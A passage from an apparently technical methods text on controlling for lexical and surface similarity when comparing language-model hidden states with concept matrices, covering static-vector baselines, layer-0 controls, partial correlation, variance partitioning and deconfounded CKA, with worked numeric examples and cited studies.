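With $\alpha=1$ for every word, function words can dominate the average. Arora, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, justify giving them less weight with a model of text in which words such as *and* are likely in any context. The resulting weight, called smooth inverse frequency (SIF), is

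$$\alpha(w)=\frac{a}{a+p(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ is the word's share of the corpus. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) follows the original choice of $a=0.001$. A word that makes up 5% of the corpus then has weight 0.02, and one that makes up 0.001% has weight 0.99. The full method also removes the direction that accounts for most of the variation between sentences.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all word vectors have length 1, each pair of near-synonyms (*dog* and *hound*, *chased* and *pursued*, *cat* and *kitten*) has a cosine of 0.7, and all other pairs of different words have a cosine of 0. With equal weights, the cosine is 0.87 between A and C and 0.57 between A and "The teacher graded the essay" (D). SIF weights lower these values to 0.70 and almost exactly 0. The SIF values look much more sensible, since A and D have only *the* in common.

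No choice of weights can separate A from B, because a word gets the same weight in any position. A word's vector also doesn't depend on the other words in the sentence. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out that *sharp* has the same vector in *a sharp pain* as in *a sharp suit*, so it is equally close to *ache* in both.

### Coverage and corpus

Static vectors exist only for words in their vocabulary. Barenholtz used GloVe vectors for 400,000 words and word2vec vectors for 3 million words and phrases, and tried to match them to the names of about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures. The static vectors covered 85–92% of the place names and 97–98% of the figures, where one known word in a name was enough. A sentence with an unknown word can still be represented by the average of its other words' vectors, but the missing word may be the most informative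 one. Missing words are mostly rare or recent, so the baseline is weakest for items that contain such words. Representations should at least be compared on the same items.

The vectors' training corpus matters too. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text because the standard vectors date from 2014 and have no entry for *covid*. One set used Wikipedia and newswire (11.9 billion tokens) and another used web pages, Reddit and books (220 billion tokens), both with a window of 10 words. The first set gained over 700,000 words, including *chatbot* and *blockchain*, but the new vectors agreed less with human judgments of word similarity:

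| GloVe vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Wikipedia and newswire, 50 dimensions | 0.265 | 0.448 | 0.652 |
| 2014, Wikipedia and newswire, 300 dimensions | 0.371 | 0.544 | 0.737 |
| 2024, Wikipedia and newswire, 300 dimensions | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.690 |
| 2024, web, Reddit and books, 300 dimensions | 0.270 | 0.470 | 0.651 |

These are Spearman correlations with three sets of ratings. All the vectors are GloVe vectors, but some contain considerably more conceptual structure than others. A researcher could make a model look better against its baseline by using 50-dimensional vectors instead of 300-dimensional ones. Any report of a static baseline should therefore include the number of dimensions and the corpus, and ideally results for more than one set of vectors.

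### Vectors for whole entities

Averaging word vectors works badly for names. The average for *New York* reflects every use of *new*, and the single vector for *Springfield* covers many towns. Word2vec's Google News vectors include single entries for some phrases, such as *New_York*, but Barenholtz found that using them made almost no difference when predicting the locations of places and the dates of people.

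*Wikipedia2Vec* (2018) learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as each word. It learns from the text, from the words around links to an article, and from the network of links between articles. Articles on two different Springfields therefore have different vectors, but these vectors don't change with the sentence in which the name appears. In Barenholtz's tests, this was a considerably stronger baseline than averaged word vectors. It covered 89% of the places but only 63% of the historical figures.

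Entity vectors are an unfair control in one respect, because the researcher supplies the correct article, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. A model that does no better than this baseline may still have identified the right entity, which the baseline didn't have to do.

### The model's own layer 0

The model's token embeddings avoid some of these problems. They come from the same training corpus as the hidden states, use the same tokenizer and have an entry for every token. Similarity already present at layer 0 can't come from processing context.

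Papadimitriou and Prince found that embedding distances between less frequent words in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B still correlated with their random initial values. This correlation had disappeared only for the 100 most common words. They also found that embedding distances increasingly followed differences in frequency rank as training went on. A layer 0 control will therefore contain some noise for rare words and will remove some frequency effects along with lexical similarity.

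Layer 0 also captures relatedness between words less well than GloVe does. One set of human ratings distinguishes similar words, such as *car* and *truck*, from merely related ones, such as *car* and *road*. Pythia's embeddings correlated with these ratings at 0.56 for similarity and 0.21 for relatedness, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe. If the concept matrix groups words by topic, GloVe is probably the stricter control, even though layer 0 belongs to the model under study.

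Token pooling matters even more at layer 0 than in later layers. All four example sentences end with a full stop, so their last-token vectors at layer 0 are identical and every distance is 0. Using the last token is also a problem for names. Barenholtz found that 97% of the place and person names had more than one token in Pythia's vocabulary, with a median of three, so the last token was often only a fragment. The remedy is to average layer 0 over all tokens, even if the study uses the last token at later layers.

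A richer static vector can also be extracted from the model itself. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) collected a word's hidden states across many contexts and took their first principal component, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. The vectors from BERT's first layer outperformed GloVe and fastText on most benchmarks. The study also found that, on average, such a vector could explain no more than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states in any layer of ELMo, BERT or GPT-2. That figure describes how one word's hidden states vary between contexts. RSA on single words usually compares different words in the same context, and static vectors can explain much more of that variation, so they are still useful baselines.

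### What the baselines give for the four sentences

The next table gives the distances between the example sentences under each measure. In every row, A and B are equally far from C, and A, B and C are equally far from D. The two rows for averaged vectors use the simplified cosines of 0.7 and 0.

| Surface matrix | A–B | A–C | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (1 − Jaccard) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
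| Cosine distance of word counts | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| TF-IDF cosine distance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bigram overlap (1 − Jaccard) | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigram overlap (1 − Jaccard) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged static vectors, equal weights | 0 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Averaged static vectors, SIF weights | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Layer 0, last token only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RSA uses only the correlation between matrices, which ignores shifts and scaling. In each of the first four rows, A–B has one value and the other five pairs share another, so these matrices differ only in shift and scale and correlate perfectly. Replacing words with bigrams separates A from B, as intended, but wouldn't change an RSA result on this set. Frequency weighting wouldn't either, because every sentence contains *the* exactly twice and the weights only stretch the scale. Both choices start to matter when the items vary in word order or in their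 share of function words. The trigram and last-token matrices are constant, so their correlation with any other matrix is undefined and they can't serve as controls.

A researcher can check the correlations between candidate surface matrices before choosing one. If bigram overlap and word overlap correlate at 0.99 on the study's items, including both adds little, and neither controls for word order.

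### Comparing scores side by side

The simplest way to use a surface matrix is to report its score next to the model's, without removing surface similarity from the comparison. The surface matrix can replace the model, to test whether it matches the concept matrix as well as the hidden states do. It can also replace the concept matrix, to test whether the hidden states match the concept matrix better than they match the surface matrix.

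Such a comparison is easy to understand and can overturn a claim if the baseline does as well as the model, but it depends on a strong enough baseline. Barenholtz re-examined a claim that 25 language models have an internal direction for pain. A direction computed from the models' activations separated sentences about pain from control sentences with an AUC of 0.91–1.00 on the main test set. An independent review had tried keyword counts, which reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85–0.88, closing about half of the gap that had seemed to rule out a lexical explanation.

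A bigger problem is that the two scores don't show how much the model and the baseline have in common. Suppose the hidden states correlate with the concept matrix at 0.4 and the surface matrix correlates with it at 0.5. The baseline scores higher, but whether the model adds anything to it depends on a third correlation, between the hidden states and the surface matrix. If that correlation is 0.8, wording alone predicts the model's full score, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it is 0.2, wording predicts a score of only 0.1, so most of the model's match with the concept matrix must have another source.

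### Word associations against fastText and BERT

Schiekiera and colleagues used the second version of the comparison. Their main reference was the model's behaviour in two word-association tasks, with more than 17.5 million trials across eight models. In the forced-choice task, each model was given a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per noun, every other noun in the 5,000-word vocabulary appeared once as an option. In the free-association task, each model produced five words in response to a noun, and this was repeated 126 times for each noun.

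For each task, they counted how often each noun led to each response, converted the counts to PPMI, and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of nouns' rows. Corpus-based co-occurrence matrices are built the same way, except that here the counts come from the model's answers.

They compared these matrices with three others. The first used fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl web pages, and the second used the last layer of BERT, with each noun in the frame "This is a …". The third was a consensus matrix, the average of the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models over all their layers. The table gives Pearson correlations with the hidden states over 500,000 sampled word pairs, averaged over models and layers. The last column covers three prompts, one that asked for the noun's meaning and two that used the task instructions.

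| Reference matrix | Overall | Hidden states averaged over 50 sentences | Hidden states from a fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| fastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Forced choice clearly outperformed both lexical baselines, but free association did slightly worse than fastText. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this difference to data density. Forced choice limits responses to a shared vocabulary, whereas free responses range over many thousands of words and produce rows with little overlap. A low correlation with a reference matrix, including a surface matrix, may therefore mean that the reference is noisy.

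BERT's low score is a reason for caution about the order from poor to rich. As a transformer, BERT should contain more information than fastText, but using a single uninformative sentence frame and the last layer apparently doesn't extract much of it.

The advantage was also smaller for close neighbours. Of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states, 20% were among its five nearest in the forced-choice matrix, compared with 15% for fastText and 16% for BERT. Most random pairs of nouns are unrelated, so a correlation over them depends heavily on how a model arranges unrelated words. The neighbour figures are probably the better guide for a hypothesis about fine distinctions within a category.

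Schiekiera and colleagues then tested whether behaviour adds anything to the baselines. They used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to predict the hidden-state similarity of two words from their similarity in the other matrices. They fitted it on pairs from 80% of the words and tested it on all 499,500 pairs from the remaining 20%, so that no test word appeared in training. They used raw counts rather than PPMI for the behavioural predictors, because PPMI depends on totals that would have included the test words.

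FastText, BERT and the consensus matrix together explained 56.9% of the variance in the test pairs. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. Adding both brought the total to 58.7%, slightly less than with forced choice alone, which can happen when the test uses new words. The benefit varied widely, reaching 15.9 points for gemma-2-9b-it with averaged sentences. The gain from forced choice shrank to 0.4 points when the average vector was not first subtracted from the hidden states.

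This test was demanding because it included the consensus matrix, which already contains most of what the models share. The gain from forced choice is therefore small, but it reflects something specific to each model. A classifier given only a word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words was 99.96% accurate at identifying which of the eight models they came from.

However, the additional structure may still depend on co-occurrence. The choices and the hidden states come from the same network, so if that network has learned corpus statistics that fastText lacks, they can affect both and produce this kind of gain.

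### Agreement between models against agreement with GloVe

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They tested whether 23 pretrained language models arrange concepts in the same way, and whether co-occurrence could explain the agreement. The models had 0.4 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia families.

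They chose about 300 words from word2vec's vocabulary and placed each in six prompts. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. The other five focused on the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The word always came just before the final full stop, and its hidden state served as its vector.

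To compare two models, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $K$ and $L$ are the tables of inner products between the words' vectors in the two models, centred so that the rows and columns average zero, then in its basic form

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This resembles an RSA correlation but uses similarities instead of distances. The basic form gives values that are too high when there are few items and many dimensions, so Hu and colleagues used a corrected version that leaves out the diagonal.

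At matching depths, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers. The baselines for this agreement were CKA between each model and word2vec, CKA between each model and GloVe, and CKA between models given scrambled prompts. The prompts were scrambled by pooling the words of all six templates and reassigning them to positions at random, which preserved the words and positions but destroyed the meaning.

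Models agreed more in normal context than in any of the three baselines. The rank-biserial correlation, an effect size, was above 0.82 in every comparison, so a randomly chosen agreement value from the normal condition exceeded a randomly chosen baseline value at least 91% of the time. The reported p-values were below 0.0001, but they deserve less weight because the 253 model pairs overlap, with each of the 23 models appearing in 22 pairs.

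### The effect of lexical density

Hu and colleagues divided the words into three groups of about 100 by lexical density, the average word2vec similarity between a word and the others. Both word2vec and GloVe matched the language models better in denser groups. Density had no detectable effect on agreement between models when the prompts were scrambled (p = 0.78).

Part of this may come from the design, since word2vec defined the groups and was also one of the baselines, but GloVe showed the same pattern. In a separate analysis of about 1,000 words, changing the prompt moved the hidden states of high-density words less, with correlations between density and movement of −0.22 to −0.32 across four models and three depths. This may help explain the pattern, because words that context moves less may stay closer to an arrangement that static vectors can describe.

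The strength of a static baseline depends on the items. A set of closely related nouns, such as animals and tools, will probably give it a higher score than a scattered vocabulary, so a researcher can't apply a baseline value from one study to another set of words.

### What the comparison with GloVe can establish

Hu and colleagues conclude that the agreement between models can't be reduced to surface statistics. Their results do show that GloVe and word2vec don't fully explain it. The models agree with one another more than they agree with GloVe, which couldn't happen if they agreed only because each contained a copy of GloVe's structure plus unrelated noise.

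But both models may have learned the same corpus statistics in more detail than GloVe can hold. Suppose the similarities between words in a corpus have two independent parts: $g$, which GloVe captures, and $h$, which it misses because it depends on longer phrases, word order or the different senses of a word. Let two models have the similarity patterns

$$m_1=0.4\,g+0.8\,h+e_1,\qquad m_2=0.4\,g+0.8\,h+e_2,$$

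where $g$ and $h$ have variance 1 and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unrelated noise with variance 0.2. The models correlate with GloVe at 0.4 and with each other at $0.4^2+0.8^2=0.8$. They agree twice as well with each other as with GloVe, although everything they share comes from co-occurrence. Removing GloVe from both by partial correlation would still leave them correlated at 0.76.

This is a realistic possibility because the models learned from far more text than GloVe did, and their objectives and architectures are similar to one another. The three Ministral models also descend from a Mistral model by pruning and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and all six Pythia models saw the same data in the same order. Agreement between families, such as Llama and Gemma, is better evidence of a common organisation, but those models also learned from large collections of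 overlapping kinds of web text.

Barenholtz states the same limit for his own comparisons. Static vectors serve as a baseline because they don't process context. A model could beat that baseline through a more sophisticated encoding of word associations or through something else, and the comparison can't separate the two.

The scrambled prompts rule out the explanation that the models agreed only because of the target words' own token embeddings. If that were so, scrambling the rest of the prompt should have made little difference. Instead, agreement fell, and the gap between intact and scrambled prompts widened in deeper layers, so a coherent context evidently contributes to the agreement. GloVe can't test this because every word appears in the same template. Averaging in the template's static vectors would add the same vector to every item, and centring would remove it.

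The fall in agreement doesn't show that the context contributes meaning, though. Scrambled prompts are unlike ordinary training text, and each model may respond to them differently, which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to concepts. Normal word order is also a regularity of the corpus, so a model that had learned only which words tend to follow *thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of* would lose that information too when the prompt was scrambled.

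A fairer static baseline would account for differences in training corpus. Two sets of GloVe vectors trained on different corpora agree imperfectly, and their agreement indicates how much a difference in corpus alone can lower the score. If GloVe matched a second GloVe no better than it matched a language model, its low score against the model would be little evidence about meaning. When a model's corpus is public, as Pythia's is, training static vectors on it would remove the mismatch. These vectors would still miss the longer-range statistics that a transformer can learn, because a table of word pairs can't contain them.

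## Partial correlation and regression between dissimilarity matrices

A partial correlation uses the hidden-state matrix $H$, the concept matrix $C$ and the surface matrix $B$ together, so it shows how much of the model's match to the concepts is shared with the surface baseline. Comparing their separate RSA scores doesn't show this. The researcher subtracts from $H$ and $C$ whatever $B$ predicts, then correlates the remainders. A positive result means that pairs the model places closer together than their wording predicts also tend to be closer in meaning than their wording predicts.

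### From three matrices to one number

The calculation starts by turning each matrix into a list. The upper triangles give three lists of distances, $h$, $c$ and $b$, with the pairs in the same order. The researcher then standardises each list by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The slope of a regression between two standardised lists equals their correlation, so the residuals are

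$$e_H=h-r_{HB}\,b,\qquad e_C=c-r_{CB}\,b.$$

If two sentences share few words but the model places them close together, their entry in $e_H$ is negative. If the sentences are paraphrases, their entry in $e_C$ is negative too, and the pair raises the correlation between the residuals.

The covariance of the residuals is $r_{HC}-r_{HB}\,r_{CB}$, and their variances are $1-r_{HB}^2$ and $1-r_{CB}^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

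$$r_{HC\cdot B}=\frac{r_{HC}-r_{HB}\,r_{CB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{HB}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{CB}^2}}.$$

Three ordinary RSA scores are therefore enough to compute it. The numerator is the observed score minus $r_{HB}\,r_{CB}$, the score that wording alone predicts.

Suppose the hidden states correlate with the concept matrix at 0.50 and with the surface matrix at 0.60, and the concept and surface matrices correlate at 0.55. Wording alone predicts a score of 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, which leaves 0.17. The partial correlation is

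$$r_{HC\cdot B}=\frac{0.50-0.33}{\sqrt{1-0.36}\,\sqrt{1-0.3025}}=\frac{0.17}{0.800\times0.835}\approx0.25.$$

At another layer, the raw score could also be 0.50 while the correlation with the surface matrix is only 0.20. The partial correlation there would be 0.48, because wording explains much less of the match.

### Removing wording from one side only

A semipartial correlation subtracts $B$ from only one of the two matrices. If the researcher removes it from the concept matrix and leaves the hidden states alone, one of the square roots disappears:

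$$r_{H(C\cdot B)}=\frac{r_{HC}-r_{HB}\,r_{CB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{CB}^2}}=\frac{0.17}{0.835}\approx0.20.$$

The square of this number, about 4% here, is the share of all the variation in $H$ that the concept explains and wording doesn't. *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019) used semipartial correlations in a brain study of people viewing partly hidden objects. The aim was to find what a purely feedforward vision network and one with recurrent connections each explained that the other did not. Only the recurrent network made a significant unique contribution when the objects were partly hidden.

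The choice between the two formulas matters most where wording dominates the hidden states, as it may in an early layer. Suppose a layer correlates with the surface matrix at 0.95 and with the concept matrix at 0.60, and the concept and surface matrices still correlate at 0.55. The partial correlation is 0.30, higher than the 0.25 in the main example. But wording leaves only 10% of the variation in $H$ unexplained, and the concept explains only a small part of that remainder. The semipartial correlation is therefore 0.09, which means the concept explains less than 1% of the total variance beyond what wording explains.

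Partial correlations therefore make layers hard to compare, because each layer's score is based on a different amount of leftover variation. Removing $B$ only from $C$ gives every layer the same target, and each score is then based on all of the variation in that layer's distances. A partial correlation is better for testing whether the variation in the model's distances that wording doesn't explain follows the concept, however small that variation is.

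### Half the correlation and 4% of the variance

A paper could use the same three correlations in the main example to report either that half the correlation remains after the control or that the concept uniquely explains 4% of the variance. The result would sound like a success in the first case and a failure in the second.

| Quantity | Value before the control | Value after | Share that remains |
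|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of standardised distances | 0.50 | 0.17 | 34% |
| Correlation, wording removed from both | 0.50 | 0.25 | 51% |
| Correlation, wording removed from the concept only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 41% |
| Variance in the hidden-state matrix explained | 25% | 4.1% | 17% |

Most of the gap comes from squaring. A correlation of 0.50 explains 25% of the variance, and a correlation half as large explains a quarter as much, or about 6%. The rest of the gap arises because the squared partial correlation, 6.5%, is a share of only the variation in $H$ that wording leaves unexplained. That variation is 64% of the total, and 6.5% of 64% is 4.1%.

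Both figures are correct, but readers can easily mistake "half" for half of the explained variance. Reporting all three raw correlations avoids this problem, because readers can then calculate every quantity in the table.

### The part that concept and wording share

Variance partitioning, also called commonality analysis, divides the explained variation in $H$ into a part unique to each predictor and a part they share. It needs one more regression, with both $C$ and $B$ as predictors. In the example, that regression explains 40.1% of the variance.

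| Part | Calculation | Share of the variance in $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 40.1 − 36.0 | 4.1% |
| Wording only | 40.1 − 25.0 | 15.1% |
| Shared | 25.0 + 36.0 − 40.1 | 20.9% |
| Neither | 100 − 40.1 | 59.9% |

The variance that the concept shares with the surface matrix is much larger than the variance that only the concept explains. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a brain study, expresses this overlap as a share of the variance that one predictor explains. By that measure, the surface matrix can also explain 83% of the variance that the concept explains here (20.9 out of 25.0).

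Partitioning doesn't show whether the shared 21% of the variance is due to the concept or to wording. If two sentences share words because they are about the same topic, and the model has encoded the topic, counting only the unique 4% understates the conceptual structure. If the model's distances instead reflect the shared words themselves, the 21% is due to wording. The correlations are identical in both cases, so without further evidence a researcher can say only that the concept accounts for between 4% and 25% of the variance.

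Some studies enter the predictors one at a time and report how much each adds. This assigns the shared part to whichever predictor is entered first. If wording is entered first, it gets 36% and the concept gets 4%, whereas if the concept is entered first, it gets 25% and wording gets 15%.

Unique shares can also be reported as percentages of either the total variance or the explained variance. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, had people arrange pictures of 30 kinds of scene by similarity. They predicted the arrangements from three matrices, based on the objects in a scene, the actions possible there, and the features of a vision network. Separating the contributions of three predictors requires seven regressions, one for every combination. Together the matrices explained 50.3% of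 the variance in the arrangements. The unique shares were 37.6% for actions, 29.0% for network features and 1.4% for objects, as percentages of the explained variance. On the same scale, the concept in the example above would have a unique share of 10% instead of 4%.

Groen and colleagues also reduced the overlap before collecting data. They repeatedly sampled sets of scenes until they found one in which the three matrices correlated at only 0.23–0.26. All three predictors then shared 8.4% of the explained variance, compared with 27.4% in an earlier study with many more kinds of scene. When the predictors share less variance, the result depends much less on how the researcher interprets the shared part.

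The same arithmetic extends to agreement between two models. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, another brain study, calculates how much two kinds of brain recording share with one hypothesis beyond a second. With two language models $H_1$ and $H_2$ in place of the recordings, the formula becomes

$$R^2_{H_1\cdot H_2B}+R^2_{H_1\cdot CB}-R^2_{H_1\cdot B}-R^2_{H_1\cdot H_2CB},$$

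where $R^2_{H_1\cdot CB}$ is the variance in $H_1$ explained by $C$ and $B$ together, and likewise for the other terms. The result estimates how much of the structure common to both models follows the concept once the surface matrix has had its share.

### When the control raises the score

A partial correlation can be larger than the raw one. The four example sentences from the first section illustrate this, with averaged static vectors standing in for the model. The SIF-weighted distances from the previous section have a Pearson correlation of 0.33 with the event matrix, which records who chases whom. Controlling for word overlap raises the correlation to 0.61.

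These vectors ignore word order, so this result can't come from hidden knowledge that the control revealed. Word overlap has one value for the pair A–B ("The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog") and another for the remaining five pairs. A regression on it therefore fits A–B exactly and leaves a residual of zero, which removes the pair that the static vectors got most wrong from the comparison. They put A and B at distance 0 although the events differ.

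In the partition, the event matrix explains only 11% alone but has a unique share of 22%, so the shared part is −11%, which statisticians call suppression. A negative share means only that the predictors explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately, and it can't be read as an amount.

*Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* focuses on unique variance because the sign of shared variance is hard to interpret when the predictors correlate strongly. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* calculates unique variance as the variance explained jointly minus that explained by the control alone, but warns that suppression can inflate the result. Both are brain studies, but the arithmetic is the same for language models. Reporting the raw score beside the partial one is a sensible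 precaution, as is looking closely at the items if the partial score is higher.

### Ranks and distances

A rank-based version uses the three Spearman correlations in the same formula, with tied distances given their average rank. This helps when hidden-state distance consistently rises with wording distance but not in a straight line. Ranking does not affect a concept matrix containing only 0 and 1, because it has just two ranks.

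Regressing the raw distances and then ranking the residuals removes only a linear effect, and can give a different result from ranking the distances before the regression. Either procedure could be called "partial Spearman RSA", so researchers should report which one they used.

The choice of distance also matters, because regression assumes that the parts of a distance add up. *The representational space of observed actions*, a brain study with ten predictor matrices, used squared Euclidean distance for this reason. Suppose two items differ by 3 on the dimensions that encode wording and by 4 on those that encode the concept. Their squared Euclidean distance is 9 + 16 = 25, the sum of the two squared differences, but their Euclidean distance is 5, not 3 + 4 = 7. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to unit length, so its parts also nearly add up, though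 the scaling can mix them if one part of the vector is much longer for some items than for others.

### Several surface matrices at once

With surface matrices $B_1,\dots,B_k$, the researcher regresses the hidden-state distances on all of them and the concept together:

$$h=\beta_0+\beta_C\,c+\beta_1b_1+\dots+\beta_kb_k+e.$$

The concept's unique variance is the $R^2$ of this regression minus the $R^2$ of the same regression without $c$. To get the partial correlation, the researcher regresses $h$ and $c$ separately on all the surface matrices and correlates the two sets of residuals.

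Suppose the surface matrix in the main example was word overlap, and the researcher adds a second based on static word vectors. This second matrix correlates at 0.50 with the hidden states, 0.50 with word overlap and 0.60 with the concept. Together, the two surface matrices explain 41.3% of the variance in $H$, and adding the concept brings the total to 42.6%. The concept's partial correlation with $H$ falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and its unique variance falls from 4.1% to 1.2%. These lower figures are more accurate only if the static vectors removed variance due to wording rather than meaning.

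*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared brain scans with small GPT models trained on Brocanto2, an artificial language. Its regression included matrices for stimulus length and for an untrained copy of the model, a control that would be useful well beyond brain research. The untrained copy gives the same token the same random vector wherever it appears, so its distances reflect shared tokens, but it has learned nothing about which words occur together. Adding static vectors as a further control would show how much learned co-occurrence explains beyond shared tokens.

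Adding controls makes the coefficients less stable if the predictors overlap. The usual measure of this is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R_i^2)$, where $R_i^2$ is the share of predictor $i$'s variance that the other predictors explain. *The representational space of observed actions* calculated it for every participant. For the concept in the example above, it is 1.4 with one surface matrix and 1.8 with two. Two surface matrices that correlate at 0.99 have factors of at least 50. Their individual coefficients then mean very little, but the estimate for the concept is unaffected because it depends only on what the surface matrices predict jointly.

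Adding a predictor can never lower an $R^2$ computed on the same pairs used to fit the regression, so even a useless concept matrix will appear to explain something. Schiekiera and colleagues avoided this by testing on new words, where forced-choice behaviour added 2.2 points of unique variance. The total variance explained averaged 58.7% but varied widely, with a maximum of 84.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the question about a noun's meaning. A two-point gain would explain about 5% of the remaining variance in the average case and 13% in the best one, so unique variance should be reported alongside the total.

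### Removing input similarity from two networks

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to comparisons between networks. Similar inputs tend to have similar representations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not, so two networks can appear to agree because of the inputs the researcher chose. Here the second network's matrix replaces the concept matrix, and the similarity matrix of the raw inputs replaces the surface matrix.

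Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the similarity matrices of the two networks and $K_0$ that of the inputs. With $\operatorname{vec}$ for turning a matrix into a list, the correction for network $m$ is

$$dK_m=K_m-\hat\alpha_mK_0,\qquad \hat\alpha_m=\frac{\operatorname{vec}(K_0)^{\top}\operatorname{vec}(K_m)}{\operatorname{vec}(K_0)^{\top}\operatorname{vec}(K_0)}.$$

The deconfounded versions of CKA and RSA then compare the corrected matrices:

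$$\text{dCKA}=\text{CKA}(d\tilde K_1,d\tilde K_2),\qquad \text{dRSA}=\rho\big(\operatorname{triu}(dK_1),\operatorname{triu}(dK_2)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation and $\operatorname{triu}$ takes the upper triangle. For dRSA, the matrices contain squared Euclidean distances instead of similarities. CKA requires matrices that could have come from inner products, and subtracting one such matrix from another can break this condition. Cui and colleagues restore it by dropping the negative eigenvalues and rescaling, which the tilde marks.

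Their demonstration used 20 small photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to every parameter of a trained one. CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

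A larger experiment compared a network trained on one set of images with 50 trained on another, to test whether each pair was significantly more similar than random networks were. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, with random networks made by adding noise, CKA identified none of the 50 pairs as significantly more similar, while dCKA identified all of them. Deconfounded RSA improved on ordinary RSA in the first two blocks but identified no pairs in the fourth. No method identified any pairs in the last two blocks, where the networks may really have differed because their training images did.

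The correction assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect. To test this, Cui and colleagues added squared and higher terms to the regression, which hardly changed the fit in shallow layers and improved it slightly in deeper ones. They acknowledge that the two kinds of similarity may not separate as cleanly in deeper layers, which could explain why the correction helps less there. They also tried regressing out the previous layer instead of the input. This identified more pairs in the deep blocks, but it discards everything that earlier layers had computed. In a language model, regressing out the previous layer's matrix would likewise show what a layer adds rather than how much conceptual structure it contains.

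The equation for $\hat\alpha_m$ also has no intercept. This is harmless for CKA, because inner products of centred vectors average zero. But distances are never negative, so a regression line forced through the origin can subtract far too much. Suppose the distances in both networks and in the input average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each network correlates with the input at 0.5, and the networks have nothing else in common. The Pearson correlation between the networks' distances is 0.25 before the correction and still about 0.25 after it, although the partial correlation is 0. Researchers who adapt the method to RSA should subtract the mean from each list of distances first.

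Cui and colleagues included one language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected fine-tuning to change the model more for languages that a classifier could easily tell apart from English. The rank correlation between language similarity and representation similarity was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with dCKA. This is a large improvement, but it is based on only four languages. The model had also learned all four before fine-tuning, so it isn't obvious that distance from English should matter so much.

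### Questionnaire items

Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, ran a direct test of wording against concept on sentences. Items in a questionnaire suit this purpose because their authors write several for each concept, often with repeated phrases. The main questionnaire had 38 items on nine concepts related to industrial parks. Feng and colleagues converted each item to a vector with Qwen3 Embedding 4B and compared five kinds of similarity:

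- raw similarity, the cosine between the vectors of the original items;
- lexical-only similarity, predicted from shared tokens, character n-grams, TF-IDF, shared word beginnings and length;
- residualized similarity, which is raw similarity after regressing out those same features;
- stripped similarity, recomputed without the tokens that occur in at least half of the items;
- paraphrase-controlled similarity, in which the average vector of 30 rewrites by Qwen3.5 9B replaces each item.

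They measured structure with a block contrast, which is the average similarity between items on the same concept minus the average between items on different concepts, divided by the standard deviation of all similarities. The share of structure a version retains is its block contrast divided by the raw version's. They also clustered the items and compared the clusters with the intended concepts using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

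| Similarity | Block contrast | Share of raw contrast | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.056 | 100% | 0.140 |
| Lexical-only | 0.876 | 82.9% | 0.140 |
| Residualized | 0.668 | 63.3% | 0.079 |
| Stripped | 0.899 | 85.1% | 0.122 |
| Paraphrase-controlled | 0.884 | 83.7% | 0.089 |

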